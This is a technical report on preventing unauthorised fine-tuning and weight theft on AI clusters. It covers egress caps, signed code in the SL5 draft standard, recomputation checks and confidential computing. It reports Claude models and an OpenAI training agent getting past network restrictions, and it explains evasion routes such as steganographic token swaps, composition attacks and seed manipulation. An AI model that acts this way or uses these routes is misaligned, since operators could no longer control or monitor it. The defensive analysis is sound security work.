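Most recent incidents involving AI agents have been failures to control which destinations the agents could reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on DNS, the system that translates website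 names into network addresses, and sent queries to an outside chatbot. A cap on outbound data designed to protect terabytes of weights would probably not be triggered by either kind of incident, because a few commands or questions take up only kilobytes.

Anthropic limits bandwidth and also prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its own security perimeter. The second control covers copies between two storage accounts at the same cloud company, which might never cross the connection where bandwidth is measured. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 also describes automatic tests of new infrastructure code. If two machines are not supposed to exchange traffic, a test tries to send some between them and confirms that the attempt fails. Such tests can catch misconfigured environments, provided that outside contractors run them too.

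### Training elsewhere and training on the host

An egress cap sized for model weights can delay fine-tuning on other machines, because training there can't begin until a usable copy of the weights arrives. It doesn't delay fine-tuning on the host, where the weights already are.

A limit on outbound data wouldn't keep the result of fine-tuning inside the cluster either. With a cap of 1 TB a day, even someone limited to 1 percent of the traffic could send out a 100 MB adapter in about 14 minutes. Rinberg and colleagues considered a smaller case, an office that runs a public model with a private adapter and sends out about 1 GB a day. An intruder using all of that traffic could take a 100 MB adapter in 2.4 hours, or in about a day if the office compressed its ordinary output tenfold.

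At f = 1 percent, moving a 100 MB adapter out of the cluster would take 100 days only if the operator limited the whole cluster to 100 MB of outbound data a day. Researchers who save activations need far more than that.

The user may not want to remove anything. Greenblatt acknowledged that intruders could instead run the model unmonitored on the company's own machines. He thought this would be considerably less harmful than losing the weights but could still cause huge problems. Anthropic has since had a milder case of unauthorised use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Claude models for work outside their assignments. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's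 most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological information. Nobody took any weights, so a limit on outbound data had nothing to detect. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

Monitoring how people use the model would address this kind of misuse more directly, but Anthropic's offline monitoring doesn't yet cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters, according to rud.is' commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

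Unauthorised training on the host also fits poorly into the categories Anthropic has proposed for regulation. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, June 2026) lists the unauthorised removal of a model's weights and their malicious modification among critical safety incidents. Someone who trains an adapter on the host and uses it there has done neither, because the original weights haven't moved or changed.

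## Signed code and capped bandwidth in the SL5 draft standard

Anthropic's limits on outbound data don't control which programs run beside the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a draft standard at version 0.1, combines a bandwidth limit with a rule that only approved and digitally signed programs may run there. It is meant to help AI laboratories protect their most capable models from theft and sabotage by foreign governments. The proposal permits fine-tuning, but an operator could use the same controls to ban it.

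The team belongs to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025 and involves security engineers from AI laboratories, data-centre companies and government. The task force states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice doesn't reach this level of security, and that laboratories will probably automate AI research before they reach it. It wants them to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

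### The security levels and the assumed attacker

SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest of five levels that the American research organisation RAND (2024) proposed for protecting model weights. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the proposal, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND's team identified 38 ways to attack the weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced governments.

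The levels differ greatly in what they demand. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, which an organisation could introduce within 6 to 12 months. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacking operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who have years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion, and a government's infrastructure.

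RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect model integrity, which unauthorised fine-tuning would violate. For example, an intruder might retrain a model to sabotage the research it helps with. RAND leaves out models that anyone can download, so a research cluster with open-weight models would have little use for most of SL5, but it might still want the controls on which programs can run.

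### Inside a Weight Enclave

The draft describes an SL5 Network with no connection to outside networks. It contains Weight Enclaves, isolated subnetworks that hold the systems with direct access to protected weights. Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research on the protected models take place inside an enclave. Elsewhere on the SL5 Network, people and AI systems may run unreviewed code in confined environments without direct access to those weights.

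Thiergart and colleagues took most of their 43 controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and added guidance for AI. The codes below come from the catalogue. An accelerator is a GPU or similar chip, and its host is the ordinary computer that sends it work.

| Control | What it enforces | Who could still override it |
|---|---|---|
| CM-7(5), software allowed by exception | Only approved programs run in the enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively | Whoever approves programs |
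| SI-7(15), code authentication | Accelerators refuse unsigned code, even for a single mathematical operation | Whoever controls the signing key; the chip maker, through new firmware |
| SC-7(10), exfiltration prevention | Hardware caps the rate at which data leaves the enclave | Anyone who can replace that hardware or carry storage media out |
| SC-7(21), isolation | Systems with access to the weights sit in their own network, inside one facility | Whoever configures the network boundary |
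| SC-49, separation of accelerator from host | The host cannot access protected memory on the accelerator, even with administrator rights | The chip maker, through new firmware |

Other parts of the draft limit what these people can do alone. At least two authorised people must be present in the rooms that house the network. Operations on the weights need two approvals, including one from a specially vetted custodian. But each laboratory decides which other commands need two approvals. An operator that wants to ban fine-tuning should require two approvals for signing programs, because otherwise one person could approve a training program alone.

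SC-49 would close a way around signed code. On an ordinary machine, someone with full control of the host may be able to change the accelerator's memory, including the weights, without running a training program there. Under SC-49, the accelerator would block such changes. Current chips don't fully provide this protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate memory and verify code. Chip makers need years to add such features, so laboratories have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

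### Signing inference and interpretability programs only

Laboratories need to fine-tune their models, and Thiergart and colleagues list fine-tuning among the operations that Weight Enclaves are meant to support. A laboratory would review and sign a training program as it would an inference program, and the accelerators would run both.

To ban fine-tuning, an operator could sign an inference server and a set of interpretability tools, and refuse to sign anything that updates weights or trains adapters. This is stronger than the image allowlists that a Kubernetes cluster can use, because the accelerator checks the signatures itself, so an intruder who took over the host still couldn't start an unsigned training program.

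A signature shows only that someone approved a program and that it hasn't changed since. Signing PyTorch but letting it run any script would leave the same gap as an approved container image that accepts users' scripts. NIST's text for CM-7(5) lets an organisation approve individual scripts and libraries, which the operator would have to do here. The draft's ban on interactive coding also rules out notebooks, in which researchers type and run code a few lines at a time.

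The signature doesn't cover the data that a user gives the program either. If the operator signs a tool that lets researchers insert any values into a layer's activations, a user could apply an adapter trained elsewhere, as on NDIF, while the accelerator runs only an approved program. A narrower tool could accept two prompts and a layer number, and copy activations from one run into the other. This would allow activation patching and leave users no way to supply an adapter, but it would also exclude steering vectors.

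### The cost of reviewing research code

Thiergart and colleagues require testing and signing before any code enters an enclave, but they don't estimate how long this takes. The total time depends mostly on how often researchers change their code.

If 50 researchers each revise their programs five times a day, and two reviewers spend half an hour each on every revision, the reviews would take 250 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 31 people. The delay might be worse than the expense. If each review comes back after one working day, an experiment that needs 20 revisions takes four weeks, while a researcher using an interactive notebook might finish it in an afternoon.

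An operator could reduce this workload by reviewing shared tools and letting researchers change only the settings. If there were ten tools, each updated once a month, and two reviewers each spent eight hours on every update, review would take 160 hours a month, or about one full-time job. These numbers are invented, but the gap between 31 reviewers and one is so large that it would remain under quite different assumptions. The drawback is less flexibility, as with any fixed menu of experiments.

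Researchers who need a new tool could develop it outside the enclave. The draft allows lower-risk models there, so a researcher could go through the 20 revisions on a small open model and submit only the final version for review. Some bugs appear only on the large model, so one review may not always be enough. The researcher could also fine-tune the small model, since the ban would not apply to it.

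Reviewing all code by hand looks least practical for the laboratories that the draft is mainly written for. Thiergart and colleagues envision a laboratory close to fully automating its research, where AI systems write and run the experiments. These systems could produce far more code than people can read. AI systems could also review the code, but attackers may design code to mislead them, as Thiergart and colleagues warn. Thiergart and colleagues propose running these experiments outside the enclave. This works for testing a new training method on a small model, but not for interpretability research on the protected model, which needs the weights.

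### Combining permitted operations

Even if reviewers approve every program correctly, someone may combine approved programs to do something forbidden. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They worry mainly about a compromised host that runs small, individually harmless operations in an order that leaks confidential data. They acknowledge that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

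A user could also assemble a training step from permitted operations, as on NDIF. The draft suggests two remedies for leaks, and either could help enforce a training ban.

The accelerator's firmware can check that operations run in an approved order and refuse any other order. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does this without trusting the host's processor. The method suits inference well because the model goes through the same layers in the same order for every token. To ban training, the operator could approve sequences that end after the backward pass, so the firmware would refuse an extra step that writes to the weights.

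Interpretability research is harder to cover with a list of sequences. In a model with 80 layers, a researcher who can choose whether to patch each layer has 2⁸⁰ possible experiments, or about 10²⁴. The operator couldn't list them all, so it would have to approve a pattern instead, such as a forward pass with an optional patch after each layer. Firmware that recognises patterns is more complicated than firmware that checks sequences against a list, so it is more likely to contain mistakes.

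**Fused kernels.** A kernel is a program that runs on an accelerator, often to perform one operation such as multiplying two matrices. A fused kernel combines several operations, so the host can't rearrange them or insert others between them. The operator would sign only fused kernels that reviewers had verified not to leak data, alone or in combination. An organisation could do this without waiting for a chip maker, but Thiergart and colleagues expect it to make the software more complicated.

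For a training ban, the reviewers would have to verify something else as well. A kernel that updates the weights and returns nothing leaks no data, so it would pass a test for leaks:

| What the fused kernel does | Test for leaks | Test for training |
|---|---|---|
| Turns a prompt into the next token | Passes | Passes |
| Updates the weights and returns nothing | Passes | Fails |
| Returns part of the weights | Fails | Passes |
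| Returns activations and gradients from a chosen layer | Depends on how much it returns | Passes alone, but fails if another kernel lets users insert their own values |

The last kernel is the difficult one because gradient-based research needs something like it. As on NDIF, users who can take gradients out and put values back in can calculate an adapter's updates on their own machines, even if every job on the accelerator follows an approved sequence or uses a verified kernel. Both remedies therefore work only if the whole forbidden calculation happens on the accelerator. To ensure this, the operator could return attribution scores instead of gradients, or accept no numerical values from users.

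The bandwidth cap wouldn't solve this problem. If a cap made copying out a 70-billion-parameter model's 140 GB of weights take 100 days, it would still allow 1.4 GB a day, enough for the activations and gradients of about 43,000 tokens at one layer. That could well be enough to train a small adapter, since Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to remove a model's safeguards.

Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of both remedies as an open question for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. Inference seems the most promising, since it needs few programs and they rarely change. An operator who wants to allow open-ended interpretability research shouldn't count on either remedy yet.

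### A hard cap and small outputs

Anthropic designed its egress limits to slow a theft until someone notices it, while Thiergart and colleagues want a cap that works even if nobody does. Hardware at the enclave's boundary would limit the rate of outbound data so that removing the weights would take unacceptably long. Software on the enclave's machines couldn't raise the limit, so an intruder who controlled all of them would still be bound by it.

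Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the bandwidth cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Where this assumption fails, they call for other controls but don't specify them. The assumption is more plausible for the laboratory they have in mind than for a company with millions of customers, because a model that mostly does internal research sends out fewer outputs.

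They also suggest ways to keep outbound data small:

- Put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, so that the data never crosses the boundary.
- Remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.
- Combine results, or extract only the necessary information, before sending anything out.
- Have the protected model write high-level experiment plans, and let less capable models outside carry them out.

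Combining results helps interpretability research a great deal. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the activations from all 80 layers of a model like Llama 3.1 70B take up about 1.3 GB. One attribution score per token per layer comes to 80,000 numbers, or 160 kB, about 8,000 times smaller. A researcher could explore the raw activations on a machine inside the enclave, but only with signed programs. Greenblatt's middle zone would suit this researcher better, since approved people could work with large amounts of data there.

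The cap does not protect valuable information that is small. RAND's 2024 report notes that an engineer could memorize a model's architecture, the design of its layers, and leave with it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, considers measures such as isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel and communication to protect research insights from the most capable governments.

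### Training across several sites

Each Weight Enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. If a laboratory needs to move more data than the cap allows, people must carry it on encrypted storage media. Without this exception, a laboratory could never move a finished model to another data centre, but weak rules about who may carry media out would undermine the cap.

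The bandwidth cap would most hinder large training runs across several sites. The sites normally exchange gradients over a network, and for a model with 1 TB of weights, a full set of gradients at the same precision is also 1 TB. Thiergart and colleagues describe what they call a speculative alternative, in which sites train by reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good results) and exchange gradients on physical media once a day. If a training step takes ten seconds, each site would complete 8,640 steps between exchanges, and the training method would have to tolerate the sites' copies of the model drifting apart over that time.

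The rule exists because nobody has settled whether long-distance links can be secure against the attacker the draft assumes, even with several encryption devices in a row. Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence and say their requirements may change in response. The answer makes little difference to a fine-tuning ban, because adapter training fits easily inside one facility.

### Outside checks and revisions since March

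An outsider could test several of these controls. The draft already requires laboratories to run exfiltration tests and to check that a sample of new accelerators rejects unsigned firmware. It also calls for logs that reveal tampering and for continuous attestation, in which the hardware signs reports of the software loaded on it. To check a fine-tuning ban, an auditor could read the source code of every signed program and compare the list of those programs with the logs. The auditor could also submit a harmless unsigned program and confirm that the accelerator refuses it.

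But the draft doesn't require an outside auditor. A laboratory's chief security officer or site security manager may certify that its buildings meet the physical requirements. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The same question applies to a list of signed programs that only the laboratory has seen.

They have invited comments from laboratories, government agencies and researchers. A web edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), marked as updated on 4 June, is still version 0.1 and has the same number of controls. The main questions for a fine-tuning ban remain open, and its *Open Questions* page still includes the bandwidth thresholds and the feasibility of approved sequences and fused kernels. According to a profile by MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart's team is now building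 mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading laboratories. Those prototypes could provide the first measurements of how much code review slows research.

Government standards are at an even earlier stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a first public draft from July, analyses threats to AI data centres and makes basic recommendations. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes the draft as voluntary and as dividing responsibility in shared data centres among operators, users and model owners. NIST accepted comments until 25 September.

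RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) comes closer to a training ban, although its purpose is again to stop theft and manipulation. It proposes SL5 facilities that only run trained models, with fixed software, one-way data links, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND considers this possible with existing technology, but recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because of the restrictions on its use. If the fixed software contained no way to update weights or load adapters, nobody could fine-tune a model there through the normal interface. Researchers also couldn't add a new interpretability tool unless the operator rebuilt and verified the software.

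## Checking outputs by recomputing them

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes rerunning a random sample of logged requests on a trusted machine and comparing the outputs, to check that the answers leaving a server are the ones its model generated. Signed programs and bandwidth caps don't show this. The check is meant to catch intruders who hide stolen weights in ordinary answers, but it could also expose a served model that someone has fine-tuned or replaced.

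### Data hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder who controls an inference server could smuggle the weights out in customers' answers while staying under an egress cap. Hiding data in innocent-looking messages is called steganography. For example, where two words fit a sentence equally well, one could stand for 0 and the other for 1, and an accomplice who receives the answer could read off the bits. Filters that look for strings of numbers or improbable text would probably miss the hidden data, because the intruder can choose natural wording.

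A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. In the sampling method that Rinberg and colleagues tested, the server adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number that sets the starting point of the random-number generator, so the same seed always produces the same noise. Someone with the weights, the prompt, the settings and the seed can therefore calculate which token the server should have picked. If an intruder swaps tokens to carry a message, the output won't match the calculated tokens.

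### From the log to the comparison

The check works like this:

1. The server that handles customer traffic logs each prompt, answer and seed, along with the model release and code version.
2. A separate verification server picks logged requests at random.
3. It runs the prompt and the logged answer through a trusted copy of the model and gets the scores for every position.
4. It recreates the noise from the seed and compares the token it would have picked at each position with the logged one.
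5. Staff investigate if the differences exceed a threshold.

At each position in the answer, the verification server calculates the next token from the logged text so far. If it generated a new answer instead, a single different word would change everything after it. The server can process all positions in one parallel pass, which is typically three to five times as efficient as generating the answer. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking inference on decentralised networks, uses the same shortcut.

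The verification server needs the weights, so someone could steal them from there too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest capping its outbound data very tightly, since it sends little besides its verdicts. It also doesn't have to be fast, so an operator can run simpler code on it and keep it mostly offline.

### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is processing, and different kinds of GPU also use different orders. The effect on token scores is tiny, but it can change which token the model outputs when two scores nearly tie.

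*MarginGate* (2026) found that varying only the number of requests processed together changed between 0.32 and 1.27 percent of tokens across five models, depending on the model and the task. Outputs from a commercial service can vary more. Rinberg and colleagues requested 1,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with the same prompt and seed, and arranged them in a tree that branches wherever answers diverge. About 5 percent of the points in the tree had two continuations. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, 0.2 percent had more than one.

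A verifier therefore can't require an exact match. Rinberg and colleagues treat the rounding differences as small random errors in the scores, and estimate how likely it is that such errors would have led an honest server to pick the logged token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, a companion paper, give a simple version of the estimate:

likelihood = Φ(−Δ / σ)

Δ is how far the logged token's total falls below the winning total, σ is the typical size of the errors, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. If σ is 0.1, a token that falls short by 0.01 has a likelihood of about 46 percent. One that falls short by 0.3 has a likelihood of about 0.1 percent, so rounding is a poor explanation for it.

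### Setting the threshold

Rinberg and colleagues set the threshold by generating answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts on an honest server and scoring every token. An operator who puts the threshold at the lowest 1 percent of these scores will flag about 1 percent of honest tokens. A stricter threshold flags more honest tokens but gives an intruder fewer alternatives.

On the largest model, the estimate gave about 0.1 percent of honest tokens the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also checked each token's rank before the noise was added. In their main results, a token that fails the likelihood test is "suspicious" if it is among the model's top eight choices and "dangerous" if it isn't. The operator can then respond less severely to suspicious tokens, which are more likely to be false alarms.

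The honest runs also have to resemble the real service. Karvonen and colleagues combined runs from different GPUs and software. For one model, switching between two software packages used in honest runs changed the results about as much as deliberately storing some intermediate values less precisely. They left one of the two packages out of their main comparison. An operator also has to decide which differences to accept, and accepting more makes small changes to the model harder to detect.

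### How much can still leak

An intruder can hide data in an answer without detection by swapping tokens only where the verifier would accept more than one. If the verifier would accept n tokens at some position, the choice can carry at most log₂ n bits. The sum over all positions is an upper limit on the hidden data, whatever the encoding. For example, if 2 percent of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, an answer can carry at most 0.02 bits per token on average. Without the check, an intruder who could send any token in the vocabulary could hide about 16 bits per token.

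Rinberg and colleagues tested two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen models, the larger with 30 billion. For the 30-billion-parameter model, they calculated that the check would leave less than 0.5 percent of the capacity for hidden data. Stealing a 1 TB model through 1 TB of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. They calculated this limit from honest traffic and didn't build an attack to test how often the check would catch it. They acknowledge that an intruder might find prompts that produce more near-ties than the ones they tested.

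The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1 percent for this result, but its list of contributions gives 0.01 percent. If false alarms are independent, 99 percent of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one flag at a rate of 1 percent per token, compared with about 5 percent of them at 0.01 percent. At either rate, an operator should add up the flags for each user or machine instead of investigating every one. Rinberg and colleagues don't recommend a particular way to do this, because an intruder could concentrate the hidden data in one account or spread it over thousands.

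Half a percent of 16 bits is 0.08 bits per token, so even under this limit someone could send out the 147 kB adapter in the NDIF example using about 15 million tokens. A large service produces that many in well under a day.

### Matching answers to requests

Rinberg and colleagues add a rule that every message leaving the inference server must match an incoming request. A gateway outside the server's control could enforce this by keeping a list of open requests, letting one answer out for each, and then closing the request. A compromised server could then send data to an accomplice only if the accomplice requested each answer, and every request would leave a record and count towards any limit on the account.

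The rule doesn't restrict what an answer contains, and an accomplice with many accounts can make many requests. The rule therefore works best with identity checks, limits on the length of answers, and the recomputation check. It also depends on all traffic passing through the gateway. Data hidden in the timing of messages would get past both the rule and the check, so the operator has to deal with it separately, for instance by sending answers at a steady pace.

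### How many requests to recheck

Suppose an operator rechecks 1 percent of requests, choosing each at random, and an intruder alters 500 answers. The chance of rechecking at least one altered answer is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 percent

If the intruder alters only ten answers, the chance of detection falls to 9.6 percent. Random checks are therefore good at finding repeated misconduct but likely to miss a single incident.

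Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1 percent of all messages carry hidden data, rechecking 460 random messages gives a 99 percent chance of catching at least one of those messages, whether the server handles a million messages or a billion. Catching at least 100 with the same confidence takes 12,460 rechecks.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- **The intruder can't predict which requests the operator will recheck.** Otherwise the intruder would alter only the others. The operator can choose after the answers have left, using a source of randomness that the inference server can't read.
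- **The log is complete and accurate.** If 400 of the 500 altered answers never reach the log, the chance falls to 63 percent. Rinberg and colleagues suggest cryptographic records that reveal later changes, but the logging system still has to record the true answer in the first place.
- **The comparison recognises an altered answer.** If it recognises only half of them, the 99.3 percent falls to about 92 percent.
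- **The intruder can't choose the seeds.** An intruder who could would try seeds until an honest-looking answer happened to contain the right bits, and that answer would pass the check. The remedy is to have a trusted system issue the seeds and limit retries.

Stealing the weights of a large model would be very hard under these conditions. An intruder who ignored the threshold and chose every token freely could hide about 2 kB in a 1,000-token answer, so stealing a 1 TB model would take 500 million altered answers. Stealing the 147 kB adapter would take only 74, and the operator would have about a 52 percent chance of rechecking at least one of them.

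### Detecting a tuned or substituted model

Recomputation should also reveal fine-tuning if the tuned model answers logged requests, because the declared weights would predict different tokens from those the altered weights or adapter produced. Suppose honest reruns differ on 2 percent of tokens and a tuned model differs on 5 percent. In 1,000 tokens, the verifier would expect about 20 differences from the honest server and 50 from the tuned model, a gap far larger than chance would explain.

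This is an inference, because neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues included fine-tuned weights in their main tests. The closest evidence in *DiFR* concerns quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The paper's method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing some intermediate values in 8 bits, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

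*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether fine-tuning can be detected, using a method that doesn't need logs or seeds. For each of 100 prompts, the method compares one answer from a service with 100 answers from a trusted local copy of the model. It scores each answer by how highly the local model ranked its tokens. If both models are the same, the service's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local scores. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for two small models on 500 examples, some harmless and some harmful, and the test detected changes within the first pass through the data. It couldn't reliably detect 8-bit versions of the models.

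*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes to a model without access to its weights. The researchers repeatedly sent the letter "x" to a service, requested one token with its probabilities, and compared the averages with earlier ones. This method detected a single step of full fine-tuning, and hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

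LoRA was much harder to detect. In one of the small models Chauvin and colleagues tested, 256 steps of LoRA training moved the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. They explain that LoRA can change the weights in fewer directions. But they also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a hundredth of the 10⁻⁴ that Zhu and colleagues used, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. An adapter that changes a model enough to be useful should be easier to detect than the deliberately faint changes they tested.

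*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes two ways a dishonest provider can try to avoid these tests. It can recognise test questions and send them to the genuine model, or it can mix genuine and substituted answers at random. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the mixing, using only the text of the answers. It adjusts for differences in settings between honest providers and counts the answers that still look unusual. With 200 requests, it flagged honest services at most 6.9 percent of the time. When 10 percent of the answers came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test cases.

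However, it completely missed a case where an earlier release of the same model generated 10 percent of the answers. An adapter may change a model even less than a new release does, so a text-only audit that finds no change is weak evidence that nobody has tuned the model. In the same study, Zhu's test also failed to detect 10 percent substitution once its threshold allowed for legitimate differences in settings. An operator who knows the real settings and seeds doesn't have to make that allowance.

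| Method | What the checker needs | Result on fine-tuned models | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation (Rinberg and colleagues; Karvonen and colleagues) | Weights, logs, seeds and sampling code | Not in the main tests | Incomplete logs or predictable rechecks |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights and ordinary access to the service | Detected LoRA within one pass through the data | Mixing in a small share of substituted answers |
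| Probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | A service that returns token probabilities | Detected one step of full fine-tuning; LoRA much harder | Recognising the repeated query |
| Text-only audit (*API-TAIL*) | Weights and about 200 answers | Not tested | A substitute very similar to the real model |

A mismatch doesn't show that anyone trained the model. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 live services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, but they couldn't tell whether the model or the software had changed. Two of the companies they contacted replied, and neither would give details. An operator can investigate a mismatch by comparing the loaded weights with a stored copy and looking for adapters.

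### Training that leaves no trace in the answers

Recomputing outputs cannot detect fine-tuning if the fine-tuned model never answers a logged request. A user could train an adapter on spare GPUs, download it and delete the copy on the cluster, while the server kept answering requests with the original model. The operator still needs job checks to prevent this.

A fine-tuned model could also pass the check if someone registered its weights as the reference. To prevent this, the operator can record a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved weights in advance and let an auditor keep a copy. The verification server would then refuse any weights that don't match the hash.

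Some tuned models differ from the original only on certain prompts. A model tuned to stop refusing might answer cooking questions almost as before but respond very differently to requests for dangerous help. If those requests are rare, a small random sample may not include any. The operator could recheck a larger share of the requests that its safety filters flag and keep sampling the rest at random.

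### Cost and privacy

If checking an answer takes a fifth to a third of the work of generating it, rechecking 1 percent of traffic adds only about 0.2 to 0.3 percent to the computing load. The engineering may be the greater burden, because the verification server has to reproduce the sampling code exactly. Many companies speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Rinberg and colleagues explain how to extend the check to this method but didn't test the extension.

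Privacy is a harder problem because the verifier needs users' full prompts and answers. An operator could reduce this exposure by sampling records soon after the answers are sent and deleting the rest. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting each user's suspicious tokens under a temporary pseudonym and examining that user's records more closely only if the count passes a limit. Prompts on a research cluster may contain unpublished experiments, so users would reasonably want to know who can read the log and for how long.

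Outsiders can check a provider's copy of an open-weight model without seeing anyone else's prompts. They send their own prompts at temperature zero, which removes random sampling, and compare the answers with the tokens the model ranks highest on their own machine. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. A dishonest provider could serve the genuine model only at temperature zero, so a thorough audit also needs the sampling seeds for requests at ordinary temperatures. If the model's weights are secret, the auditor would have to work inside the company or trust its verification server.

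### Replaying research jobs

Interpretability research complicates this check because researchers change activations on purpose. In NDIF's three-neuron example, a verifier with only the prompt and seed would flag a legitimate result. The log therefore has to include the user's intervention code or graph, any arrays the user uploaded, and the software versions. The verifier can still replay the job in one pass if the same change applies at every position, but may have to repeat the generation step by step if the code depends on what the model has written so far.

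Replaying a job also means running the user's code near the trusted copy of the weights. The operator would have to confine that code at least as carefully as on the original server, because a job that could alter the reference model would make later checks worthless.

Returned activations can hide more data than text can. If honest reruns often differ in the last bit of each value, an intruder could hide data in those bits without causing a suspicious mismatch. One activation vector of 8,192 values could then carry about 1 kB, while a token of text could carry less than a tenth of a bit. Rounding the values before returning them would remove most of this capacity but would also make them less precise.

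Even a perfect match shows only that the server ran the job as submitted, so a job that trains an adapter through permitted operations would also match. A reviewer could find such a job by reading the logged code, or by noticing that a user keeps uploading the same small arrays with slightly different values.

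## Proving which program and weights ran with confidential computing

Recomputing answers can't reveal a job that trains on spare GPUs and never answers a logged request. Confidential computing could stop that job before it starts by keeping the weights encrypted until the hardware proves that an approved program is running. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, explains how to do this for inference. The paper excludes fine-tuning and interpretability research, so using its design to ban fine-tuning goes beyond what it proposes.

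The design involves three parties who may not trust one another: the model's owner, the person who sends it data, and the provider that runs the machines. On a research cluster, these could be an AI laboratory, a visiting researcher and a university.

### Hardware that identifies software

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Even the operating system's kernel can't read its memory, and debugging tools don't work inside it. Some TEEs hold a single program, while others, called confidential virtual machines, hold a whole virtual computer.

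Isolation alone doesn't let a remote party verify what is inside. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, points out that a dishonest host could load a different program and claim that it was the right one. To detect this, measured boot computes a hash of the firmware, the operating system and the program as the machine starts, and any change to them produces a different hash. In attestation, the hardware signs a report of these hashes with a key rooted in the chip. Anyone who trusts the chip maker can check the signature and compare the hashes with the expected ones.

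Attestation may miss software that the machine loads later. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* warns that the measurements normally stop at the kernel, so someone could alter an application on disk without changing the report. To prevent this, NVIDIA encrypts the disk and adds a small program to the measured start-up files. That program must pass attestation before it gets the disk key.

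### One request from start to finish

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, a request goes through these steps:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and stores them. A key management service holds the key that decrypts them.
2. Engineers review the program that will load and run the model, build it, and give its hash to the key service.
3. The provider starts the program in a TEE, and the hardware measures it.
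4. The program creates a temporary pair of encryption keys, one public and one private. It sends the key service an attestation report that includes the public key.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with its approved list. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the public key and sends it back, so only the program in that TEE can use it.
6. The program decrypts the weights and loads the model.
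7. A researcher's computer gets an attestation report from the program, checks it in the same way, and uses the public key to encrypt a prompt.
8. The program decrypts the prompt, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

The first six steps happen when the server starts, and the last two repeat for every request. If someone adds an optimiser to the program, the hash changes in step 3, so the key service withholds the key in step 5. That person still has the encrypted weights but can't train them.

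### Releasing the key only to programs that can't train

To ban fine-tuning, the key holder would review each program and approve only those that can't be made to update the weights or train an adapter. Signed code, as in the SL5 draft, prevents unapproved programs from running on the accelerator. With key release, an unapproved program may run but can't get the weights. This restriction also applies to the cluster's own administrators, as long as they don't control the key service.

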